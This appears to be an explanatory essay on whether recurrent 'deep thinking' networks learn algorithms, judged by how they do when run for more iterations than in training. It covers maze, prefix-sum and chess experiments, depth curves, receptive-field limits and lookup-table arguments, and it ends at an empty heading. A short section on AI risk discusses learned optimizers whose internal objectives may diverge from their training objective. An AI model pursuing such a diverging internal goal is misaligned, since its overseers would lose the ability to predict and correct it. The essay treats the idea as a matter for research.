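# Running recurrent networks for longer as evidence that they have learned an algorithm

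## Recurrent networks that can be run for longer

A recurrent neural network repeatedly applies the same group of layers to its own output. Most recurrent networks read a sequence, one word or time point per step, so the length of the input determines the number of steps. Others take in a whole problem at once and then repeat their layers over it, so the experimenter can choose the number of repeats. Researchers at the University of Maryland call their networks of this kind deep thinking networks. After training on small mazes or short strings of bits, some of these networks solve much larger problems of the same kind when run for longer.

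Similarly, a person who can add three-digit numbers column by column can also add thirty-digit numbers, given more time and paper. It is an open question whether training has taught the networks an algorithm, meaning a step-by-step procedure like this one, or a collection of memorized patterns and narrow rules of thumb that happen to work on larger problems when the layers are run more times.

### A block of layers that repeats

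A neural network is a function made of simpler functions, its layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored constants, adds up the products and replaces every negative result with zero. The constants are the weights. Training adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs on a large set of solved examples come close to the correct ones, and afterwards they stay as they are. Schwarzschild (2023), in *Deep Thinking Systems*, writes a network of k layers as

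f(x) = ℓₖ(… ℓ₂(ℓ₁(x)) …)

and k is the network's depth. In a feed-forward network each layer has weights of its own, and the data pass through each layer once. A feed-forward network of 44 layers therefore does 44 rounds of arithmetic on an easy problem and 44 on a hard one. There is no way to ask it for a 45th, because no weights exist for a 45th layer.

A recurrent block is a group of layers that the network applies repeatedly with the same weights, and each application is an iteration. Between iterations the network keeps a hidden state, an array of numbers that the block takes as input and replaces. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, defines the state as containing "the complete dynamic information of the network". The hidden state is the only result of the computation that carries over from one iteration to the next, so it must hold whatever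 the network has worked out so far.

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, write the whole network in one line:

f(x; m) = h(r^m(p(x)))

The encoder p turns the problem x into the first hidden state, the block r turns each hidden state into the next, and the head h turns the last one into an answer. Applying r for m iterations is written r^m, so r^3(s) means r(r(r(s))). In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) used one layer for p, four for r and three for h on bit strings. Ten iterations therefore make 1 + 10 × 4 + 3 = 44 layers and twenty make 84, with the same weights.

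That last point is what makes the experiments possible. The weights of r describe a single application of the block and do not depend on m. An experimenter can train with m = 30, which is then the training depth, and test with m = 300 without changing a single weight. But nothing in the formula promises that a 31st iteration will be of any use. Training only ever graded what came out after 30 iterations at most, and a block that has reached the right answer by then may well go on to spoil it. (Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this with recall, which feeds the original problem into the block again at every iteration, and with progressive loss, a training objective that discourages the network from counting iterations.)

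Deep thinking networks can also accept larger inputs, because all their layers are convolutional. A layer computes each position of its output from a small neighborhood of the input, three positions wide on a string or 3 × 3 on an image, and uses the same weights everywhere, so it can process 32 bits or 512. The hidden state grows with the problem because it holds a set of numbers for each position (128 per pixel in the maze networks of Bansal and colleagues). Testing on a larger maze therefore involves a larger hidden state as well as more iterations.

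### Forerunners

Every part of this approach existed before 2021. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, trained a repeated convolutional block, the Neural GPU, to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits, and found no errors on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. Only a few of the 729 networks in a typical search did this well, though, and *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) reported highly structured inputs on which the model still fails. The Neural GPU takes as many steps as its input has symbols, so its design does not allow extra steps on the same problem.

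Graves's adaptive computation time lets a recurrent network take a number of steps that isn't fixed by the length of its input. An extra output of the network determines after each step whether to stop, and the training objective penalizes the steps taken. The puzzle solver in *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) has an optional learned halting signal derived from this method.

In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a network called NeuroSAT to judge whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. When it ran for more iterations, it solved formulas much larger than any in training. A recurrent successor in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) also improved when the number of iterations rose from 25 to 125.

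*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) replaced the fixed stack of distinct layers in a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with one shared block that is applied repeatedly. A version that learned when to halt averaged 2.3 steps per position on questions that require one fact and 3.8 on questions that require three.

### Three tasks, and what counts as solved

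Much of the work on deep thinking networks uses three tasks that Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) released as a software package with *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*. In each task, the network receives an array and must label every position yes or no. Scoring is by exact match, so an answer counts as right only if every label is right.

The simplest task is computing running sums modulo two, which the papers call prefix sums. The input is a random string of bits. Each output bit is 1 if the input up to and including that position contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the running totals are 1, 1, 2, 3, so the correct output is 1, 1, 0, 1. A programmer could solve this for strings of any length with a short loop. The task is hard for a network because each output bit depends on every input bit up to that position,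 so changing one input bit flips every output bit from there onward.

The harder problems here are longer strings. Experimenters usually train networks on 32-bit strings and test them on strings of 36 to 512 bits. Exact match is a stricter measure for longer strings, which matters when comparing scores across lengths. A network that got each bit right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get about 72 percent of 32-bit strings entirely right but fewer than 1 percent of 512-bit strings.

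A program makes each maze from a square grid of junctions. It opens passages between them by depth-first search until they form a spanning tree, which connects every junction and contains no loops, so exactly one route joins any two points. The program picks two junctions at random as the ends and draws the maze as a color image with black walls, white passages, and a red and a green square for the ends. The network must mark the pixels on the route between them. A "9 × 9" maze has only 25 junctions because the count includes the walls. At two pixels per cell plus a border, its image is 24 × 24 pixels.

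Larger mazes are treated as harder, and they generally are, but the start and end are placed at random, so a large maze sometimes has a short route. Per-pixel accuracy would overstate the networks' performance, because most pixels lie off the route and an output that marked nothing would get them right. Exact match understates it. When Bansal and colleagues tested a network on 100 mazes of size 201 × 201, 20 counted as failures because of only one wrong pixel each, out of 166,464.

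The chess task differs from the others. Its puzzles come from Lichess, a free chess server that uses a chess engine to search its users' games for positions in which one next move is clearly best. The network takes as input twelve 8 × 8 grids, one for each type and color of piece, and gives every square a score. Its answer is correct if the two highest-scoring squares are the ones where the best move starts and ends.

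Chess puzzles all use a 64-square board, so their difficulty is measured by rating rather than size. Each time a user attempts a puzzle, Lichess updates both ratings as though the user and the puzzle had played each other. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested them on 100,000 rated above. These ratings measure how often people fail, and people can fail because the winning move looks ugly to them as well as because it takes long calculation. Schwarzschild and colleagues concede that the ratings may be weak stand-ins for algorithmic complexity. So when extra iterations help a network solve highly rated chess puzzles, that is weaker evidence of a longer calculation than when they help a network solve larger mazes.

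*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) still trains on 32 bits and tests on 512, and still splits Lichess puzzles by rating. Its third task is Sudoku, which it grades by the number of backtracks a puzzle needs. Unlike a chess rating, this measure counts steps of a computation.

### How to read a depth curve

A depth curve plots a network's accuracy on a fixed set of test problems against the number of iterations at test time, with the weights unchanged throughout. In an early example, Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT with 26 iterations on formulas with at most 40 variables, then tested it on formulas with 200 variables. It solved under 10 percent of them at 26 iterations and 25 percent at four times as many. The weights and formulas were the same in both cases, so the additional iterations must account for the gain.

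Many plots of accuracy against iterations shade the training depth, which is the first place to look. If accuracy on hard problems is already high there, the network did not need more iterations, and its success is little evidence that repetition helps. If accuracy is low there and climbs afterward, the extra iterations account for some of the network's success. Some curves then stay level for hundreds of iterations, while others fall, sometimes to zero, which researchers call overthinking. A feed-forward network has only one depth, so it usually appears as a horizontal line for comparison.

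Plotting accuracy against iterations on easy problems provides a useful control. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that more iterations lowered accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point on problems of the training size. The networks already solved nearly all of the easy mazes and bit strings, so they had almost no room to improve.

Exact-match accuracy hides partial progress. A network that extends a correct route by a few cells per iteration scores zero until the route is complete, so a sudden jump in the accuracy curve need not mean a sudden change inside the network. The curves also tend to average several separately trained networks, and an average of 50 percent could come from networks that each solve half the problems or from some that solve nearly all of them and others that solve almost none.

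Results also depend on which iteration's output is scored. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* scored the output from the iteration with the highest confidence, so a point plotted at 25 iterations may show an answer from an earlier one. Bansal and colleagues note that this rule slightly reduces the effect of overthinking. They used it for the older networks in their main comparisons but not for their own networks.

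### Why the question matters for AI risk

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training could produce such a system without anyone intending it, and its internal objective might agree with the training objective on familiar cases but diverge from it elsewhere. The seriousness of this risk depends partly on whether ordinary training produces search or planning in networks at all, and small puzzle solvers are a convenient place to investigate this. Raising m and counting correct answers requires no access to weights or hidden states, so the same test could in principle work on a system whose internals nobody can read. However, evidence that a network has learned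 an algorithm is not enough to show that it is an optimizer, because some algorithms, such as the loop for running sums, involve no search. Hubinger and colleagues also define an optimizer by its internal structure, explicitly not by its input-output behavior, so a behavioral test can make one explanation of the internals more likely than another but cannot prove that explanation by itself.

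## What a gain from extra iterations can show in principle

A rising depth curve can be evidence that a network has learned an algorithm, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much the claim asserts and on what else could make the curve rise. Much of the answer to both questions follows from the design of the networks and some arithmetic, without any experiment.

### Three strengths of the claim

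The weakest version of the claim is that the network emulates an algorithm, meaning that it gives the same outputs, including the same wrong ones. The errors matter because correct algorithms agree on every problem they solve. Breadth-first search explores a maze from the start in all directions at once, while depth-first search follows one passage to its end before trying another. In a maze with a single route, both return the same answer, so a network with a perfect score on such mazes matches both. If the maze has loops, depth-first search may return a detour where breadth-first search returns the shortest route, and the network's answer can then be evidence against one of them.

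Step-by-step agreement is a stronger claim. It requires a fixed way of translating hidden states into states of the algorithm, so that each iteration's translation matches the algorithm's state at the corresponding step. For running sums, a researcher might read from the hidden state how much of the string has been added up and whether the total so far is odd or even. Some networks are trained to match an algorithm's steps. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) describes two benchmarks, CLRS and SALSA-CLRS, that supply a hint for every step of a known algorithm during training on small graphs and then test on larger ones. Deep thinking networks get no hints, and their training grades only answers. If their intermediate states matched those of a known algorithm, that would be a finding about what training had produced, whereas with hints the trainers supply the steps.

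Even then, the matching states might play no part in producing the answer, because a hidden state could contain a correct running total that no later layer uses. The strongest version of the claim is that a particular mechanism produces the answer, and supporting it requires an intervention. An experimenter would change the stored total at position 20 from odd to even, leave everything else alone, and check that every output bit from position 20 onward flips, as it would if someone overwrote the running total in a program.

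A depth curve contains only scores, so it bears directly on emulation but not on any stronger claim. Even for emulation it is weak evidence, because it shows how many answers were right but not what the wrong ones looked like.

### What else could make the curve rise

Suppose a network's accuracy on large problems rises as it runs for more iterations than it did in training. A scalable algorithm, meaning one that works at any problem size given enough steps, would produce this gain, but so would several other things.

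One possible reason for a gain is that each iteration lets the network use input from farther away. A convolutional layer combines only neighboring positions, so after too few iterations the network has to produce part of its answer without access to the relevant input. More iterations could therefore help even a network that uses a fairly crude method.

Another possible explanation is that extra iterations make the output look more like the answers seen in training. Every maze answer in training is one unbroken line between the red square and the green one. A block that repeatedly erased stubs and closed gaps would push many outputs toward such a line without working out where the route goes, and it would need more repeats in a larger maze because there would be more stubs and gaps to fix. If the maze has a single route, an unbroken line through white passages that joins the two squares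 and has no side branches is also the correct answer, so this procedure would get full marks on exact match.

Accuracy can also rise with extra iterations because the network gets more attempts and a selection rule picks a good one. If each of 25 iterations had an independent 5 percent chance of producing the right answer, and the rule always picked a right answer when there was one, accuracy would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72 percent. Schwarzschild and colleagues scored the output with the highest confidence, which allows some of this effect, since they found confidence to be a good guide to correctness. The effect can't be large on bit strings, because a blind guess at a 40-bit answer is right about once in a trillion tries. A handful of attempts would matter only if the outputs were already nearly correct.

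A gain from extra iterations can also come from a rule that works only on the kind of maze used in training. The mazes have no loops at any size, so a rule that relies on this, such as dead-end filling, will also solve large mazes, and its depth curve will look just like that of a more general method. Whether to call such a rule an algorithm for one class of mazes or a narrow heuristic is partly a matter of wording, but the practical question is where it stops working.

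If a network succeeds because its training examples resemble the test cases (coverage), its accuracy should already be high at the training depth and stay flat rather than rise with further iterations. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) uses this difference in the first of its four criteria for useful test-time depth, but notes that such behavioral criteria do not by themselves establish that a network learned a particular algorithm.

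The table gives the result that each explanation predicts for the main kinds of test.

| Explanation | Accuracy against iterations | Disturbance during a run | Problems altered in ways other than size | Hidden state over a long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable algorithm | Rises past the training depth; larger problems need more iterations | Recovery if each step consults the problem again, otherwise perhaps none | Correct wherever the algorithm is valid, with the algorithm's own errors elsewhere | Stops changing, or changes harmlessly, once the answer is right |
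| Growing reach | Rises until reach covers the problem, then levels off | No definite prediction | No definite prediction | Little useful change after reach is complete |
| Relaxation toward a familiar-looking answer | Rises as flaws in the output disappear | Return to a tidy answer, possibly to the wrong problem | Tidy but wrong answers where several look plausible | Settles on wrong answers as readily as on right ones |
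| Extra attempts with selection | Rises if the best output counts, stays level if a preset iteration counts | Little lasting harm | Depends on how well confidence still tracks correctness | Keeps moving; right answers come and go |
| Rule valid only on the training distribution | Rises, as for a scalable algorithm | As for a scalable algorithm | Fails when the change removes the regularity that the rule relies on | May settle, as for a scalable algorithm |
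| Coverage | Flat, and already high at the training depth | No definite prediction | Success only near the training examples | No useful change after the training depth |

A scalable algorithm and a narrow rule differ in only one column. Without that column, no amount of testing on larger problems will distinguish them. The disturbance column is also less decisive than it may seem, because even a real algorithm can fail if its working memory is erased. If a network has no recall, erasing its hidden state also erases the problem, so no method could recover the answer.

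### How far information can travel

Of these rivals, growing reach is the one that arithmetic can check. With the three-wide filters that Schwarzschild and colleagues used for running sums, information moves at most one position per layer in either direction. Their networks have 1 + 4m + 3 layers after m iterations, so an output can depend on inputs up to

4m + 4

positions away. Recall adds a layer to the block. Bansal and colleagues equate 2,000 iterations with 10,004 convolutional layers, which is 5 × 2,000 + 4, so their networks with recall have a reach of 5m + 4 positions. That assumes three-wide filters throughout. Their paper gives the width explicitly only for the first layer, and if the recall layer's filters were one position wide, the figure would go back to 4m + 4.

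The last bit of an n-bit answer depends on the first bit of the input, n − 1 positions away. In a random string, that first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other bits are, and changing it flips the correct last bit. If the first bit is too far away to affect the network's last output bit, that output is right exactly half the time, whatever the weights, so exact-match accuracy cannot exceed 50 percent. Schwarzschild and colleagues encountered this limit in training. Their networks could fit N-bit strings with fewer than N layers only if they used dilated filters, which skip positions and so span more of the input per layer.

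On 40-bit strings the first and last bits are 39 positions apart. Nine iterations give a reach of 40 and ten give 44, so a network run for ten iterations has access to the whole string at every position. In the experiments of Schwarzschild and colleagues, such networks solved only 31 percent of 40-bit strings, and with additional iterations recurrent networks got above 90 percent on longer strings than those in training. The limit on reach cannot account for gains that come after the ninth iteration. Schwarzschild and colleagues drew the same conclusion from a control, a feed-forward network with as much reach as 16 iterations that did far worse. Information may still move more slowly than the limit allows. A network that moved its running total three positions per iteration would need 13 iterations to carry it across the string, and it would keep improving until then. But the network learned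 to move information at that speed, so the speed is part of what is under investigation.

In a 512-bit string, the last bit is 511 positions from the first. A network with recall has a reach of 5m + 4 positions after m iterations, so it cannot predict the last bit better than chance before iteration 102, or iteration 127 if information moves only four positions per iteration. At the training depth of 30, its reach is 154, so it can only guess the last 357 bits. The architecture therefore forces part of the rise, because any network that solves these strings, whatever its method, must score low for the first hundred iterations and higher later. To that extent, the need for more iterations on longer strings is not evidence about what training produced. The height that the curve reaches afterward is evidence, because a network with access to all 512 bits may still combine them incorrectly. The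 best networks of Bansal and colleagues took about 200 iterations to reach that height, roughly twice the minimum.

Schwarzschild and colleagues plotted a network's confidence in each bit of a 40-bit answer over 11 iterations and found that it settled the early bits first and the final bits last. They noted how similar this is to a simple program that moves along the string. But by the same arithmetic, bit 10 can be right from iteration 2 and bit 40 only from iteration 9, so something like this sweep would appear in any network of this design that solves the task at close to full speed. The plot is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the network matches the program step by step.

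The limit hardly matters on the other two tasks. A 59 × 59 maze is 118 pixels wide without its border, and a network with recall and 3 × 3 filters covers that distance in 23 iterations, fewer than the 30 it had in training. On a chessboard, one iteration is enough. The limit therefore can't explain why accuracy on those problems improves beyond the training depth. A method that follows the passages of a maze may take far more steps than the width of the image suggests, because the route winds, but those extra steps are due to the method rather than the filters.

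### Lookup tables and the argument from size

A skeptic could grant all this and still maintain that no set of correct answers reveals how a system arrived at them. The best-known version of this argument is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which describes a machine that holds typed conversations by lookup. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour, a huge but finite number. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the one so far and types the next line. It would respond to anything as sensibly as a person, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The machine behaves like a person but works differently, so behavior does not determine the process that produces it.

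An obvious objection is that such a machine could not exist. Block put the number of conversations at around 10¹⁵⁰⁰, more than the number of particles in the universe, but answered that the machine only had to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as a capacity for sensible responses, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. The claim that a particular trained network has learned an algorithm isn't a definition, so feasibility matters to it. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) recounts how critics of John Searle's Chinese Room, a related thought experiment, argued that the giant table is a fiction that would not fit in the observable universe, and that a compact program with the same behavior calls for a different explanation, in terms of abstract concepts and capacities for reasoning.

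Deep thinking networks are also far too small to store a complete table of answers. There are 2⁵¹² possible 512-bit strings, about 10¹⁵⁴. Based on the layer sizes that Bansal and colleagues report, their network for running sums has about three million weights, or 100 million bits of storage at 32 bits per weight. Even at the training length of 32 bits, a complete table would take up about 137 billion bits, and the networks solve nearly all new 32-bit strings without any extra iterations. So the argument from size is sound, but it doesn't depend on the depth curve.

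The random choice of test strings rules out a lookup table. Even a table with 100 million entries would have less than a 1 in 10¹⁴⁶ chance of containing a randomly drawn 512-bit string. The number of tests is not enough to exclude a table by the bound in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, an essay on inferring a program's structure from its behavior. The essay derives that a table reproducing k tests needs at least 2k log₂(2k) bits if all the inputs and outputs differ. For 10,000 test strings that is about 286,000 bits, and the network could store hundreds of times that much.

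Ruling out a complete table does not show that a network has learned the intended algorithm. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that a program too short to be a table may still compute a different function that agrees with the intended one on the inputs tested. Block allowed for something similar when he suggested a hybrid machine with a modest number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that vaguely imagined tricks prove nothing and insists that the argument rest only on an exhaustive table. He may be right in the debate about minds, but for a network with three million weights an exhaustive table is impossible, and compact tricks are the realistic worry. For example, a rule that depends on mazes having no loops takes no more room than one that also handles loops, and it may well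 take less.

An algorithm can also use a table. A correct program for tracking whether a running sum of bits is odd or even can consist of a four-row table, which gives the new total (odd or even) for each combination of old total and next bit, plus an instruction to consult the table once per bit. The program scales to longer strings because the table stays the same size.

Block's argument assumes that the machine and the person behave identically. A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes his conclusion on the ground that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. One possible difference in behavior is timing. McDermott notes that a person needs longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a table that printed its replies at a fixed rate could be told apart from a person, and he has the table store a delay for every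 character. A depth curve is evidence of the same kind. A method that works through a string takes longer for longer strings, whereas there is no reason that retrieving a stored answer would. A table with stored delays is possible in principle, but training rewards only correct answers, so it would not favor storing the delays.

### Why a flat curve does not show the absence of an algorithm

A network may have learned an algorithm even if its accuracy does not improve beyond the training depth, because all the steps the problem needs may fit within that depth. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 44-bit strings with 10 iterations and found that they solved every 16-bit test string after four, one more than the minimum that reach allows. Accuracy could not improve after that. An experimenter who saw only the results beyond the training depth could not distinguish this success from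 coverage.

A drop in accuracy with extra iterations is ambiguous too. A program that computes the right answer and then keeps writing to the same memory will destroy the answer, but it still contains an algorithm and only lacks a way to stop. A network could also have learned a procedure tied to its training schedule, with one operation at iteration five and another at iteration six, which fails once the schedule runs out. Or the network may enter hidden states that it never reached during training. According to *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) traced failures of recurrent models on longer inputs to such states. In each of these cases, the drop shows that the network is not scalable, but it doesn't show what the network does on problems of the size it was trained for.

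A lack of improvement with extra iterations is evidence against a scalable algorithm only when the problem is too large to solve in the number of iterations used in training. If a network still solved no 512-bit strings after 500 iterations, it would have had ample iterations to take in the whole string and finish the computation, so it would be hard to argue that it had learned a method that works for strings of any length.

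### Weighing a result

The usual way to express how much a result should shift an opinion between two explanations is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | algorithm) / P(result | rival)

and the calculation has to be done separately for each rival. Some invented figures show why. Suppose that a network with a scalable algorithm would show a clear rise on 40-bit strings, after reach is complete, 80 percent of the time, and that a network relying on coverage would do so 2 percent of the time. The ratio is 40, and someone who began with even odds should end at 40 to 1. If a rule valid only on the training distribution would show the same rise 70 percent of the time, the ratio is about 1.1 and the odds barely move. One curve can be nearly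 conclusive against coverage and nearly worthless against a narrow rule.

On 512-bit strings, the low scores before iteration 102 have a likelihood ratio close to 1 against every rival explanation, because the architecture guarantees them. The evidence for a learned algorithm comes from the accuracy after that point. A flat curve on problems that fit within the training depth also has a ratio near 1, because we would expect it from either an algorithm or coverage.

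Likelihood ratios from several tests can be multiplied only if the tests are independent under each explanation, and tests at different sizes are not independent. A rule that relies on the absence of loops and succeeds on 33 × 33 mazes will very probably succeed on 59 × 59 mazes from the same generator, so the second success adds little evidence. Ten mazes with loops would better distinguish such a rule from a more general algorithm than ten thousand larger mazes without loops.

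## Networks trained on small problems and tested on large ones

The first easy-to-hard experiments with deep thinking networks, in 2021, tested them on problems only slightly larger than those they were trained on. A year later, networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes could solve 59 × 59 mazes, which have 36 times as many junctions. Whether a network can solve much larger problems depends on details of its design and training that hardly affect its score on small ones.

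### Slightly longer strings, slightly larger mazes

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 32-bit strings and on 50,000 mazes of size 9 × 9. They tested them on strings of 40 and 44 bits and on 10,000 mazes of size 13 × 13. When run for the same number of iterations as in training (9 to 11), the networks got 25 to 35 percent of the 40-bit strings entirely right. With more iterations, accuracy on the harder strings passed 90 percent.

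Maze networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes when run for 20 iterations, and over 70 percent when run for 25. Twenty iterations are already enough for information to cross a 13 × 13 maze, so limited reach can't explain the gain. Chess accuracy also rose with extra iterations, but only modestly.

### Feed-forward networks as controls

Every iteration adds layers, so gains like these might come from depth alone. To check, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained feed-forward networks that matched the recurrent ones layer for layer but gave each block its own weights. At equal depth, the recurrent networks did only slightly better. With 44 layers, they solved 31 percent of 40-bit strings, while the feed-forward networks solved 25 percent. On 13 × 13 mazes, the figures were 30 and 23 percent. Sharing weights between blocks helps somewhat by itself, but most of the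 success on harder problems came from the extra iterations.

Adding layers helped the feed-forward networks much less. Those with 132, 264 or 528 layers all fitted the 32-bit strings well, but their best scores were 53 percent on 40-bit strings and 27 percent on 44-bit strings, and the 528-layer networks reached neither. The 53 percent is still real extrapolation, because a network that handled the first 32 positions perfectly and guessed the last eight would get only one string in 256 right. Since a network that can't reuse its layers can go a few bits beyond its training length, extrapolating that far is weak evidence of a scalable method.

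Another check on mazes used dilated filters, which widen a network's reach without adding layers. With these filters and 36 layers, recurrent networks solved 50.5 percent of the 13 × 13 mazes, compared with 26.5 percent for feed-forward networks. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained both kinds of network directly on the harder sets, both solved over 99 percent of new strings and over 97 percent of new mazes. The feed-forward networks could therefore learn the larger problems, and failed only when trained on small problems and tested on large ones.

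Comparing recurrent and feed-forward networks still doesn't control for the number of weights. A feed-forward network with 16 blocks has 16 sets of block weights, while a recurrent network has one, and more weights leave more room to memorize. The depth curve avoids this problem because it compares the same recurrent network at different numbers of iterations.

### Overthinking

Extra iterations can also make a network less accurate. One of the maze networks that Schwarzschild and colleagues trained with six iterations reached the correct route at iteration 7, kept it at iteration 8 and got a few pixels wrong at iteration 9. Bansal and colleagues call this overthinking and found that it gets much worse in longer runs. They rebuilt the 2021 design with more filters per layer (400 instead of 120 for strings) and a training depth of 30. Its accuracy peaked at 95 percent at iteration 42 on 48-bit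 strings and at 86 percent at iteration 40 on 13 × 13 mazes, then fell on both. On chess puzzles the decline became serious after about 70 iterations.

The rebuilt design solved none of the 512-bit strings. In this design, the last bit of the answer can't depend on the first bit of the input before iteration 127, and the network begins to deteriorate around iteration 42. It had little chance of reaching the right answer even if each of its steps was roughly right, so the score does not show what it had learned about running sums.

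Bansal and colleagues suspected two causes and devised a remedy for each. The network might gradually lose information about the problem, or it might have learned operations tied to particular iteration numbers, which would be useless at iteration 200.

### Recall

In the 2021 design the network reads the problem once, through the encoder, and from then on the hidden state holds the only record of it. If each iteration distorts that record slightly, a thousand iterations may ruin it. Recall stacks the original problem x onto the hidden state φ before every iteration, and an additional convolutional layer reduces the pair to the shape of the hidden state again:

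φₖ = r([φₖ₋₁, x])

The block can then rebuild any information the hidden state has lost. When Bansal and colleagues damaged the hidden state during a run, only networks with recall recovered.

A feature similar to recall was essential in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*. Without it, training produced a block that returned its hidden state unchanged, and exact-match accuracy was zero. Deep thinking networks without recall, by contrast, learn small problems well and fail only on large ones.

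### Progressive loss

Progressive loss changes the training procedure and leaves the network as it is. Training normally records every operation of a run, then traces the error in the answer back through the record to work out how to adjust each weight. With a training depth of m, the algorithm of Bansal and colleagues does the following for each batch of problems:

1. Draw a random number n between 0 and m − 1, and a random number k between 1 and m − n.
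2. Run the block n times without recording anything.
3. Starting from the hidden state that results, run the block k more times, now recording, and measure the error of the output. This error is the progressive loss.
4. Run the block m times from the beginning, recording throughout, and measure the error again. This is the ordinary loss.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × progressive loss.

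Suppose that m is 30, n is 12 and k is 7. The network starts from its state after iteration 12, and training adjusts the weights so that seven more iterations bring it closer to the answer. The next batch might start at iteration 3 and run for 20 more. Because the starting and stopping points vary, training does little to reinforce an operation that is useful only at iteration five. With m at 30, the recorded stretch, k, averages about eight iterations.

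The weight α sets the balance between the two losses. Bansal and colleagues tried several values for each task and settled on 0.01 for mazes, 0.5 for chess and 1 for strings, which removes the ordinary loss.

### Much larger problems

With both remedies, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved 97 percent of 512-bit strings after about 200 iterations, and networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 97 percent of 59 × 59 mazes. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, that Bansal and colleagues report for each design at its best iteration. All the recurrent networks had a training depth of 30, and the feed-forward networks had the same number of layers.

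| Design | 48-bit strings | 512-bit strings | 13 × 13 mazes | 59 × 59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 design | 94.6 | 0.0 | 85.6 | 0.0 | 78.8 |
| Progressive loss only | 97.7 | 11.3 | 86.1 | 0.0 | 82.3 |
| Recall only | 100.0 | 96.2 | 99.9 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| Recall and progressive loss | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 | 97.3 | 82.7 |
| Feed-forward | 27.2 | 0.0 | 38.2 | 0.0 | 61.2 |

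On strings, most of the improvement in accuracy comes from recall. Adding progressive loss barely changes the final accuracy, although it roughly halves the number of iterations needed. On 59 × 59 mazes, networks without recall solved nothing, and adding progressive loss to networks with recall raised their average accuracy from 83 to 97 percent. It also made training more reliable, reducing the spread around the average from 15 points to less than one.

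Bansal and colleagues then ran their networks for 2,000 iterations on a hundred 201 × 201 mazes. The networks solved 74 exactly. Another 20 answers had one wrong pixel, which exact match counts as a failure, and no answer had more than seven errors. The paper also shows a solved 801 × 801 maze. Its main text gives 20,000 iterations for that run and a caption gives 10,000, but the stated depth of 100,004 layers fits the larger number. Because this is a single success, it doesn't establish a failure rate at that size.

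The maze results rule out several rival explanations. Coverage can't explain them because the training mazes don't resemble the test mazes: a training maze has 25 junctions, and a 59 × 59 maze has 900. Growing reach stops mattering after about 23 iterations. Repeated attempts can't explain the results either, because the networks with both remedies didn't need the rule that picks the most confident iteration, and their curves stay flat after rising. But a narrow rule that works on any maze without loops would produce the same table, and so would a process that tidies the output until it forms one unbroken line.

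On chess, adding both remedies to the 2021 design raised accuracy by about four points. Either remedy alone reached nearly the same peak accuracy, but only the combination stayed accurate over many iterations. On still harder puzzles, all the networks reached what Bansal and colleagues describe as an apparent ceiling. These networks solved over 99 percent of their training puzzles but only about 94 percent of new puzzles of the same difficulty, so they had partly memorized the training set. Networks with both remedies showed no such gap on strings or mazes. The chess gains are therefore poor evidence for a learned algorithm.

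### Equal on small mazes, unequal on large ones

On new 9 × 9 mazes, all five designs in the table scored between 99.7 and 100 percent. On 59 × 59 mazes, they scored 0, 0, 83, 97 and 0 percent. These scores could not have been predicted from the 9 × 9 results, because many different functions give the right answer on nearly every small maze, and the training data do not determine which of them a network will compute.

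Success on moderately larger problems can also mislead. Bansal and colleagues tried a loss that penalizes long run times by counting errors more heavily at later iterations. The resulting networks solved over 99 percent of their training mazes and 93.8 percent of 33 × 33 mazes, which have more than eleven times as many junctions, but no 59 × 59 mazes. Someone who had stopped testing at 33 × 33 would probably have concluded that the networks had learned a method for mazes of any size. The failure could come from a flawed rule or from a sound rule whose hidden state drifts in long runs, and the scores are consistent with both. On 512-bit strings, networks trained with the same penalty averaged 72 percent.

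A second variation fixed n at 0, so every training run began at the start of the problem but still stopped at a random iteration. Accuracy on 512-bit strings fell from 97.12 to 90.27 percent, which suggests some benefit from starting at random intermediate states. The effect is small, however, and with spreads of 1.88 and 5.95 points, the ranges of the two groups overlap. Bansal and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

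### How choices by the experimenters affect the scores

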